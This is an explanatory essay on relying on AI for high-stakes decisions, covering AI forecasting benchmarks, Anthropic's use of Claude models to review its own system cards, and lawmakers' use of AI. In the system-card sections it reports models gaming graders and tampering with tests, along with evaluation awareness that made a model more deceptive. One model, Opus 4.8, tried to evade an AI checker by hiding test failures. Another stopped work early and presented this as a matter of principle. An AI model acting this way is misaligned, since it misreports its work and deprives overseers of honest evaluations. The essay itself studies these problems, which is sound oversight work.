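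The researchers also took the median forecast in each group, much as a committee might settle on its middle view. These results matter more to a board than the individual ones. Without the bitcoin question, the error of the median was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the bad assistant. So although the bad assistant's users were individually more accurate than the control group, their median was less accurate. This is probably because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out in a median, while a shared adviser pushes everyone in the same direction. With the bitcoin question included, the bad assistant's group had the best median, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion. Still, directors who all ask the same chatbot before a meeting could lose some of the benefit of being a group.

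Every group in this trial had some kind of AI, so the trial can't show how people would have done without AI. The bad assistant also had no outcome to promote. Its errors were large and often easy to doubt, unlike leaving one forged invoice out of a summary.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) put 78 people into 26 teams of three, 14 with access to a language model and 12 without, and scored them on 30 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. People's abilities predicted the accuracy of the assisted forecasters, but the models' benchmark results did not. Some participants adopted the model's answer with little thought, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others reasoned back and forth with it. The study didn't assign these habits, so it can't separate their effects from the abilities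 of the people who had them. Still, the results give a board some reason to care about who uses the assistant as well as which assistant it buys.

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

AI forecasting has improved much since the 2023 trial. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the rest from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

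AI may have matched superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system searches for current information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

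By October, according to Harford, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best AI system 68.8. An ordinary person's forecasts averaged 62.8. The index gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for answering "50%" every time, so even the best forecasters, human or AI, are far from perfect. A forecaster would score 68.9 by always giving a 68.9% chance to whatever then happened, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

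One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones now. The benchmark adjusts for difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score they are compared with stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters add that many questions favour AI because they depend on access to data, and that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

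Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen score by giving people and AI programs, or bots, the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters competed as a team against ten of the best bots on 99 questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score was

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. The bots averaged −1.25. That is roughly the score they would get if the professionals had given the correct outcome an 80% chance and the bots 79%. A year earlier the bots had averaged −20, which is closer to 80% against 65%.

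*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at −0.26, far too small to distinguish from chance. The four best individuals were all human, though, and the professionals took six of the top ten places. Open competitions have also become close. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind after bots took five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest that was still running in August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest's leaderboard is public.

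On ordinary forecasting questions, AI now performs about as well as the best people. How much accuracy a board loses by not using AI depends on who makes the forecasts instead. It would probably lose very little by hiring superforecasters who agreed to work without AI, but a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). A board that relies on its own members may lose more. Directors know their business better than the ordinary people in these comparisons, but their expertise may help less than they expect. Harford recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts over many years and found that they did little better than chance.

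Directors who do consult a strong forecaster also have to decide whether to adjust its answer. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting to chess, where people could improve on a computer's play for about ten years before the computers became too strong. If forecasting goes the same way, a director who raises the assistant's estimate from 4% to 8% on a hunch will usually make it less accurate. But adjusting the estimate is one of her few defences if the assistant is slanted.

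### Forecasts about AI itself

When the board considers expanding an AI's authority, it wants to know what will happen if it approves the proposal, compared with what will happen if it doesn't. The usual benchmark question isn't conditional in this way. Alexander reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters at this, and they are preparing a new test.

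A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. If firms that let agents make payments suffer less fraud than others, the reason could be that agents are good at spotting forgeries, or that only firms with strict controls dare to use them. A forecaster could correctly predict low fraud at such firms without telling the wholesaler what effect its own approval would have. Alexander describes an attempt to study causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed. The wholesaler can't replay its year, but it could let the agent act alone in paying a random half of its suppliers, within a low cap, and compare the two halves. The comparison would measure common mistakes fairly well but rare frauds poorly.

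Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He gives the example of a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the year ended. Some experts doubt that forecasting AI poses a special problem, and a single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But a run of misses in the same direction is harder to explain by luck.

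It isn't obvious which way a board should correct for this. If forecasters underestimate AI, both the payments agent and the software that fraudsters use against it may soon be better than they expect. Underestimating the agent would lead to false refusals, while underestimating the fraudsters' software would lead to false approvals.

There are few direct comparisons of people and AI on such questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI research. People answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o 52.5%, barely better than guessing. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current systems are much stronger. Many of the advances had already happened when the people took part. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but half-remembered news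 could still have helped. The Metaculus tournaments include questions about AI companies, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. These questions test knowledge of business and politics more than knowledge of what AI systems can safely do.

Human specialists may not give better forecasts either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looked at predictions that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, subject experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. A board that replaced its AI forecaster with an AI expert would therefore have little reason to expect more accurate forecasts, though the expert might better explain how an agent could fail.

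The wholesaler also needs finer accuracy than these contests measure, because its vote depends on whether the chance of a weakness is above or below 5.7%. Suppose one adviser estimates a 3% chance of a weakness for every payments agent it assesses, another estimates 10%, and 10% is right. The first adviser's Brier score will be worse by only 0.07², or 0.0049, on average. Luck affects the scores so much more than this that the board would need the outcomes of about 290 separate agents before it could expect the better adviser to lead by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Nobody has such a record yet. Two forecasters with nearly the same benchmark score could therefore give the board opposite advice, and the board could not tell from the scores which one to believe.

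The board will also discover wrong approvals more easily than wrong refusals. If it approves the agent and the agent pays a forger, the mistake will appear in the accounts. But if it refuses a sound agent, it will never find out, because the agent never gets to act alone. An adviser that is too cautious could therefore go years without a recorded mistake.

The answer also depends on values. If the directors decide that the harm to unpaid small suppliers makes a failure as bad as losing £3 million instead of £2 million, the threshold falls from 5.7% to 3.8%. A forecast of 5% would then be a reason to refuse, where before it was a reason to approve. No future event can show which valuation was correct, so an AI's skill at choosing one can't be scored. The board can keep this choice for itself by asking the assistant only for a probability, not for whether to approve.

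None of this means that directors judge AI better without AI help. They face the same shortage of past cases, and most have never tracked how accurate their forecasts were. The benchmark results support using AI for the parts of the decision that resemble ordinary forecasting, such as how many invoices the firm will receive next year or whether a new payments rule will pass. They give much weaker support for trusting its assessment of the agent.

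### What a director can check

Checking an AI's answers matters more when the AI or its maker has a stake in the question, because a good record on neutral questions doesn't rule out bias on these. A model could forecast oil prices very well and still understate the risks of a payments agent sold by the same company. So it makes sense to judge each use of AI by how easily somebody can catch a bad answer.

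Finding documents is among the safest uses of AI. If a director asks for every trial payment that followed a change in a supplier's bank details, she can open each record and see whether it fits. She can't see the records the assistant missed, but an auditor could secretly add 20 such payments to the files before the search and count how many the assistant finds. An assistant that misses one in ten would find all 20 only about 12% of the time, so finding them all is decent evidence that it misses few. The planted records must look like the real ones, or the test will overstate how well the assistant searches.

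Calculation is easy to check too. Anybody with a spreadsheet can confirm that the break-even chance is 5.7%, and an accountant can rerun a longer analysis line by line. The assumptions need more care. If the assistant supplied the £2 million figure for a serious fraud, somebody has to find out where it came from, because a figure of £1 million would almost double the break-even chance, to 10.7%.

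A director can't check a forecast when she needs it. She can only check how similar forecasts turned out, and the board can start collecting some before it votes. While clerks still approve every draft, the board could ask the assistant each week how many drafts they will reject and why. Three months of these forecasts would show whether the assistant can predict the agent's everyday mistakes. They would provide little evidence about whether it can predict rare forgeries, and a steered assistant could be accurate every week and slant only the forecast that decides the vote.

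Open-ended recommendations, such as an answer to "Should we approve?", are the hardest to check because they combine facts, forecasts and values, which leaves the most room for persuasion and selective presentation. It is safer for the directors to ask for the strongest arguments on each side and investigate them one by one. They might learn of a type of fraud that none of them had heard of, which would be useful even if the assistant had a motive for mentioning it.

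Some tasks are harder to check than they look. To summarise the board paper, the assistant has to decide what matters, even though the task seems similar to finding documents. The director could instead ask for a list of every failed payment with its record number, sorted by amount. The trial had 72 failures, so she could read the whole list before the meeting.

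## Anthropic's release reviews, in which Claude checks the evidence about Claude

The wholesaler's board has 18,000 trial payments to judge, but a company that develops AI models may have more than a million records of how a new model behaved in training, and it needs AI to go through them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how it does this in its system cards, the long reports on abilities and safety that it publishes with major models. Releasing a model expands its authority, because the public can then use a program that only staff and a few testers had used before, and many customers will let it act for them. Claude models now help to run the tests, summarise the results and review the system card.

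### How Anthropic approved Claude Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), staff tested several versions saved during training, including some without safety training, and counted the best score any version achieved. Specialist teams reported on what the model could do, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised their report. The report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the company's policy on catastrophic risks. These two decided which safeguards the model needed, and Anthropic released it with those in place.

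Anthropic had to judge carefully whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. If it could, the policy required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Opus 4.6 beat most of the scores that Anthropic had set for ruling out this ability, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

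Zero out of 16 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if 17% of staff had believed that the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic conceded that it was finding it harder to be confident that a model hadn't crossed such thresholds. It wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so that its compliance with the policy wouldn't depend on this kind of subjective judgement.

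### A model that debugged its own tests

People made the final decision on releasing Opus 4.6, but the model had helped produce the evidence. Under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with aims its makers didn't intend) could use this work to influence measurements of its own abilities.

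For example, suppose a test program crashes whenever the model takes a forbidden shortcut. A good repair would make the program record the shortcut. If the repair instead made it skip those runs, the model's score would improve, and an engineer in a hurry might notice only that the program had stopped crashing.

Anthropic judged the risk small because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The lack of evidence is less reassuring because some of the tests may have run on software that the model had helped to repair. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of having such goals before testing, and the tests catch 80% of the models that have them and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to 0.4%. If tampering lets half of the models that would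 have failed pass, a clean result lowers the chance only to 1.2%, and if tampering always works, the chance stays at 2%.

So Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on its confidence in its training methods. That confidence may be justified, but it concerns deliberate sabotage. A model could also spoil a test accidentally by writing a careless fix, and Anthropic warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

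Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, addressed the wider danger. Its threat model is that an AI with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or manipulate its decisions, making serious harm more likely later. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic examined six ways this could happen, which included doing poor safety research on purpose, planting hidden weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of future models. In each case, the model has to attempt something harmful and get away with it:

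P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Anthropic uses its tests of the model's behaviour to judge the chance of an attempt, and its monitoring and security to judge the chance of success. Separating the two is sensible, but AI tools supply some of the evidence for both. If a shared blind spot made each estimate five times too low, the estimated chance of a successful attempt, which is their product, would be 25 times too low.

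Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also reported errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

### Mythos Preview reviews the report on Opus 4.7

According to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff widely use an early version of the model. It then offered the model only to selected partners, for cybersecurity work.

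In April, Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to check its report on another model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section, which covers unwanted aims and behaviour, and access to internal Slack discussions. It asked Mythos Preview whether the draft misrepresented anything important, left out major concerns or had other flaws.

*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary by an outside reader, quotes the reply. Mythos Preview called the draft a fair summary but said that some of the opening bullet points were "milder" than the detailed sections or the language researchers had used during the work. It added that staff had put the assessment together "under real time pressure", would have liked more time to resolve some questions, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. It advised readers to take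 these limits into account.

The main open question concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition, Opus 4.7 became more deceptive. The effect was modest but slightly larger than in earlier models. Anthropic called the results "moderately concerning" because some of the model's honesty might depend on it apparently believing it was being tested. The wholesaler would have the same problem if its payments agent handled invoices carefully only during trials.

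The commentary credits Anthropic for publishing the review, but objects that the company never explained why this finding didn't block the release. It contrasts this with Mythos Preview, which it says Anthropic held back because the company no longer trusted its own tests. Anthropic's stated reason was mainly the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far. The choice of reviewer is therefore less strange than the commentary implies. The objection about Opus 4.7 still stands, because a warning is of limited use to decision-makers who haven't said what would make them stop a release.

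The timing also limited the review's value to the public. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Anthropic published the card alongside the model's general release. Customers could read the reviewer's caveats only once the model was on sale.

### The review of Opus 4.8

Mythos Preview did the same job in May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reprints the request and the review. Mythos Preview could search many of the company's Slack channels, including nearly all the discussion of the assessment, and could have other AI agents investigate particular points. It found the draft "broadly accurate and candid", with no false statements and no sign of bad-faith omissions.

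Mythos Preview's most useful criticism concerned Opus 4.8's attempts to guess what would satisfy a grader, even where that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic had noticed such attempts in about one training episode in a thousand, and the draft concluded that they hadn't led to worse behaviour. Mythos Preview pointed out that there was no test specifically for training-gaming, in which a model acts to score well in training whether or not it does what its developers want. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

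The criticism matters because "we found no effect" can mean either that a good test found nothing or that nobody ran the right test, and a busy executive could easily miss the difference. At the wholesaler, this would be like writing in a board paper that the agent paid no forged invoices when the trial included none.

Mythos Preview also raised two smaller points. Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, and Mythos Preview said the draft could have connected users' reports of this habit more clearly with evidence from inside the model. It also asked the staff to confirm that one claim about the end of training was true of the version they were about to release.

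### How the reviewer repeated itself

Anthropic told Mythos Preview not to read or anchor on earlier reviews of this kind, and listed places where it might come across them. Anthropic found that without this instruction, the model discovered material about its own review of Opus 4.7 and wrote a very similar review for Opus 4.8.

This is a case of anchoring, and it could have misled Anthropic. Opus 4.8 had problems of its own, such as the speculation about graders, and a reviewer working from the old list might have checked only whether the new report covered the old problems. Readers who compared the two reviews might also have taken their similarity as a sign of reliability, when one was largely copied from the other.

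Telling a reviewer to ignore earlier reviews is less effective at preventing their influence than removing them. Anthropic could block access to the relevant messages. The draft may also bias a reviewer that reads it first, because the reviewer sees which concerns the company chose as important before forming its own view. The reviewer could instead list the main concerns from the internal records and submit the list before opening the draft.

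### What these reviews can and cannot catch

Anthropic continued the practice with later models. In July, Mythos 5, a newer model, reviewed the draft on Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Mythos 5 noticed that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents. Internal reports suggested that Opus 5 could pass on those agents' claims to users without checking them. Mythos 5 also thought the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft and said it planned to study both problems further.

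This is the best evidence in favour of the reviews, because the company changed its report in response. The reviewer was also checking for a human failing, since staff who have worked on a model for months and want to release it may soften a summary without meaning to. Similarly, a director who could search all of the finance team's messages might discover that the board paper had played down the forged invoice.

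But the reviewer compared a report with what staff had said about the model and did not run new tests on the model. If all the staff had missed a flaw, their messages would probably show no sign of it, and an accurate review would still call the report fair. Outside testers can find such flaws. For Opus 4.8, they included the UK government's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a security firm that ran a week-long contest in which people tried to make the model follow malicious instructions hidden in its data.

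The reviewer and the reviewed model also come from the same family, so they may make the same errors. For example, their developer may have taught both to overlook the same thing. The reviewer can even lose track of which model it is judging. In its June review of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview referred to "my alignment properties", which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 identifies as a mistake. The slip may be trivial, since the request greeted the reviewer as Claude and both models go by that name, but a company would worry if an outside auditor made a similar slip about its accounts.

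Anthropic also thought that the June review was slightly more positive than the reviewer's own list of concerns justified. It published the review with that comment but without the list, so only staff can compare the review with the list. Anthropic had asked the reviewer for a short summary suitable for publication, without commercially sensitive information.

A model might also try to get past an AI checker. Anthropic describes one session in which a second model checked the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's work and told it to continue if tests were failing. Opus 4.8 read the checking program and decided that the failures didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and tried to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the portion being checked. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card lists another case, in which Claude tried to pass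 off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

Anthropic says attempts to bypass AI graders are very rare, and its automated monitoring caught Opus 4.8 in this case. So the episode also shows that AI can catch misbehaviour by another AI. It is a good reason for a company to give its checker the whole record and to keep the checking program where the model can't read it.

Anthropic could measure how much the reviews catch by deleting a few known concerns from a draft and counting how many the reviewer notices are missing. It could give the same draft to another company's model and to a person who hadn't worked on the assessment. If all three missed the same deletions, more reviewers of the same kinds would probably not help much.

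### Later criticism, and other developers

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, remained a problem after it came up with Mythos Preview in April. In November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticised the system card for Mythos 5.2. An AI-run analysis had found signs that this awareness shaped a choice the model made in 43% of test conversations, compared with 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If it made the model behave better in tests than in ordinary use, the results would make the model look safer than it is.

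Outside readers can also question parts of a card that the Claude reviews do not cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses the same card and complains in a section heading about the risk of AI automating research that "We Are Being Gaslit Here". In its cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic asked Claude to review only the alignment section and covered this risk elsewhere. A favourable review of that section therefore does not show whether the company judged the risk correctly.

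It is harder to say how much other developers use AI this way. Grading one model with another is common across the industry, but companies say less about using models to review their release reports. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compares Anthropic's reporting with that of its competitors, drawing on four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, and did not test the models.

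None of the sources cited here describes OpenAI or Google DeepMind asking a model to compare a release report with staff discussions, though either company may do so without publishing the results. A company that discloses such a review invites criticism that a silent competitor avoids, so a board choosing between vendors shouldn't count the disclosure against Anthropic. The board should ask the other vendors which models helped to build, run, grade and summarise their tests.

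### Which steps people could do without AI

People already fill in the staff survey, write the stress-testing team's criticism and make the final decision. Anthropic could ask them not to consult Claude for these tasks, which would add little work. Their experience with the model would still influence their opinions, but someone who had never used it would struggle to judge whether it could replace a researcher.

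People could also debug the test software themselves, but that might delay the release. If the company wouldn't accept a delay, it could at least stop a model from repairing its own tests and have an engineer approve every change that could affect a score. An older model could do the repairs. It might share the new model's faults, but it would have a longer record of use.

Reviewing the draft is another task well suited to people. The alignment section for Opus 4.8 is about 70 pages long, so someone from outside the team could read it in a day or two, then spend two weeks searching the internal messages and interviewing researchers. This person would probably read fewer messages than Mythos Preview, but could ask about things people had said in meetings and never written down. Anthropic could run both reviews without showing either reviewer the other's conclusions.

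The broad behavioural tests would take people much longer. For Opus 4.8, two Claude models acted as investigators in about 2,600 sessions based on some 1,300 scenarios, and another model scored the results. If a person needed two hours for each session, the work would take 5,200 hours, or nearly three years for one full-time employee. At that rate, one person could run 100 of the sessions in five weeks, which would show whether the AI investigators were missing obvious problems. Anthropic reports that its two investigators generally agreed, but both were Claude models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a person would be.

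There are too many training records for people to read without AI. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts and flag surprising or concerning behaviour. For Opus 5, it used Opus 4.8 to summarise about 1.5 million. At ten minutes each, reading that many would take one person 250,000 hours, or about 140 working years. Researchers read the summaries and some of the transcripts behind them. Anthropic also had Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the claims that stood out.

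People could do part of this job by reading a random sample of transcripts. If a habit appears in 0.1% of transcripts, as the speculation about graders did, people who read 3,000 have a 95% chance of seeing it. That would take 500 hours, or about a week for a team of twelve. To have the same chance of seeing a habit ten times rarer, they would need to read 30,000 transcripts, which would take 5,000 hours. The rarest behaviour may be the most dangerous, so a company that relied only on human readers would miss some of the behaviour it most needs to find.

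Anthropic could instead have people check the AI's reading. Suppose they read 1,000 random transcripts that Claude had passed as harmless, which would take about 170 hours, and found nothing wrong. Up to about 0.3% of the other passed transcripts could still contain a problem, or around 4,500 if Claude had passed nearly all of the 1.5 million. The check therefore couldn't rule out a rare and serious fault, but it would show whether Claude regularly missed common ones.

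## Lawmakers who regulate AI without using it

Anthropic's staff work with Claude every day, but many of the politicians who could limit what Claude may do have hardly used a chatbot. For *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, a report for the news site Axios, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) spoke to more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they had never or rarely used AI. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, didn't think he had ever used it.

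These were interviews rather than a survey, so they don't show what share of Congress avoids AI. Age doesn't fully explain why some members avoid it. Don Beyer, a 76-year-old congressman, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

Pallone later defended himself in a statement that compared AI with heroin. He argued that people can know a drug needs regulating without taking it, and that members of Congress needn't talk to chatbots all day to know they should rein in a dangerous technology. Senator Tim Kaine said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgement more than a machine's.

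Some of their colleagues were astonished. One House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said that anyone overseeing AI has to use it regularly. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, argued that politicians have to understand what AI can do before they can work out what to do about it. A Republican senator, also anonymous, thought that several lawmakers had a knee-jerk hostility to AI partly because they used it so little. If that is right, inexperience will lead to false refusals. It could equally lead to false approvals by people who don't realise how much an AI agent can do once it has access to a bank account.

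### Trying a system and asking its advice

A lawmaker can try an AI system to learn what it does, or ask it how Congress should regulate it. The arguments for and against these two uses are quite different, but both sides talk about "using AI" as if it were a single activity.

Pallone's heroin comparison counts against the claim that every regulator must be a regular user. But drug regulators rely on trials in which people take the drug, and a legislature likewise needs somebody to test the AI and report back. The comparison also has no bearing on whether lawmakers should take a chatbot's advice about an AI bill, because drugs don't give advice. Flaherty's argument, on the other side, doesn't address that question either. A senator could follow it by spending a week setting tasks for the latest agents without asking any of them how to vote.

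Trying a current system is a quick way to correct an outdated impression of AI. Someone who last used a chatbot in 2023 may think of AI as a program that writes clumsy poems, and so misjudge a bill about agents that move money. But a short trial is a poor way to find rare faults. The wholesaler's payments agent got 72 of its 18,000 trial payments wrong (0.4%), so a director who watched it handle 50 would have about an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.996⁵⁰), and might become more confident in it as a result.

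Regular use can also turn into reliance. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama. He compared it to sitting with an expert, but admitted he couldn't know whether the answers were fully correct. He is learning how fluent ChatGPT is, and it is easy to mistake fluency for reliability.

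Legislators could get most of the benefit of trying an AI system without asking for its advice. They would choose the tasks themselves, include some whose answers an auditor already knew, and ask it nothing about the bill. If the review banned the use of AI, its rules would need an explicit exception for this session. Legislators would still need the full test records to learn about rare faults.

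### Abstaining members with assisted staff

A lawmaker who never uses a chatbot may still receive a lot of AI-assisted work from staff. Congressman Cleo Fields doesn't use AI, according to The Washington Post, but his press secretary uses Claude to find local reporters. She won't let it write anything in his name. Other offices are less careful. One aide said that the subcommittee he works for had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions.

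Choosing witnesses is a powerful way to influence a hearing. If a chatbot's suggestions for a hearing on AI agents favored people who sell them, every member present would hear a slanted selection of evidence, including those who had read only printed material for a month. Members also encounter AI in the background of everyday technology. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told Otterbein and colleagues that his experience of AI was mostly limited to what appears when he searches on Google. Senator Susan Collins said that it occasionally pops up on her phone.

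So the abstainers aren't conducting an AI-free review. They lack direct experience of the technology, and they are not insulated from its influence either.

### What the rules of Congress cover

The Senate limits which AI tools its staff may use, but the reason it gives is access to Senate data. A March 2026 memo from the office of the Senate's chief information officer, which 404 Media published, approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for use "with Senate data". FedScoop reported that each employee can have a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. Claude was not among the approved tools, although House staff may use it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

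Budget testimony to the Senate Appropriations Committee for the 2027 fiscal year describes the same approach. Officials were reviewing more than 40 additional tools for possible use with Senate data, and planned to look at AI agents and at models that offices could run on site instead of in the cloud. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they don't protect against steered advice, because a chatbot can keep a senator's files secure and still give a slanted summary of a bill that would cost its maker money.

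The House goes a little further. Its guidance forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot, make deepfakes, or use AI for personnel decisions or for finalising legislation. The last two rules do concern who decides. In practice, though, an aide can finalise a chatbot's draft just by glancing at it and sending it on. The Washington Post found nobody who knew of a staff member formally disciplined for breaking either chamber's rules, and most of the staff it interviewed didn't know the rules.

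The House bought a version of Copilot that is designed to refuse requests to criticise parties or politicians. This may prevent some embarrassing press releases, but it wouldn't prevent a slanted answer about AI regulation that doesn't mention any party or politician.

A rule meant to protect independent judgement might bar staff working on a bill from using models from any company the bill would affect. But a bill on AI developers in general would affect Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which would leave its drafters with no chatbot from the Senate's approved list. Staff as well as members would then have to review the bill without AI, and Congress would have to give the staff more time or more colleagues to make up for it.

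Individual offices can be stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets her staff use AI to streamline their work but not to produce final products such as speeches, partly because, she said, she didn't want "absolute schlock" in her memos. Her office looks for violations through unannounced spot checks, whereas Congress as a whole mostly depends on staff to report their colleagues or themselves.

### Krell's proposed amendment in California

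Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution on December 7, 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to...* (2026). The amendment would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber (54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the state Senate) and then voter approval. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill because she wants voters to discuss what role AI should have.

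The amendment would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation. It would still allow AI in the legislature, even for drafting. Krell thinks AI can be very helpful for research and for compiling, comparing and summarising laws, but she wants to prevent a machine from taking over the judgement.

Krell did not explain how anyone would show that this had happened. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a measure needs to be precise about what people can't use and who can't use it.

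Suppose a bill lets AI agents make payments for customers up to a fixed limit. An aide asks a chatbot for a sensible limit and puts its answer, $20,000, in the draft. The committee debates the rest of the bill but never mentions the figure, and both chambers pass it. If a court considered only who voted, it would find that people made the decision. Legislators always vote, so a court using that test would never strike down a law under the amendment. If the court instead looked at where the limit came from, it would find that a chatbot picked it and nobody reconsidered it, but that standard might put a great many laws at risk. The court could also ask whether the legislature would have chosen $20,000 without AI, but nobody could answer.

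One possible test, which wouldn't require tracing the use of AI, is to have a named legislator give reasons for each main provision on the record and answer questions about them. This would probably have exposed the $20,000 figure. It wouldn't expose a legislator who had also asked a chatbot for the reasons, although follow-up questions from an opponent might.

Invalidation is also an odd remedy for anyone worried about AI gaining authority, because it could remove limits on AI. Striking down a law that expanded what AI may do would restore the old limits, but the amendment would apply equally to laws that restrict AI. A company facing a large fine under a safety law would have good reason to search for evidence that a chatbot had settled one of the law's clauses, and if the company won, the restriction would disappear. Sending the disputed clause back for a fresh debate and vote would be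 less destructive.

Krell would still allow AI summaries, which can steer or anchor their readers. Her amendment is aimed at lawmakers openly handing a decision to AI, so it would leave them about as exposed to steered advice as they are now.

AI has already helped write law about AI. In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes. He disclosed this, so his colleagues could take it into account. A rule requiring lawmakers to disclose their use of AI would be easier to apply than Krell's line between assisting and replacing, but it would depend on their honesty.

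### A president cites Gemini

Public anger may restrain politicians more than any rule has so far. In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Gemini to support his view that investigative agency chiefs should be allowed to attend cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians objected that AI-generated answers should not guide government decisions. Cary Coglianese, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, summed up the reaction for NPR as "We elected a president, not an algorithm."

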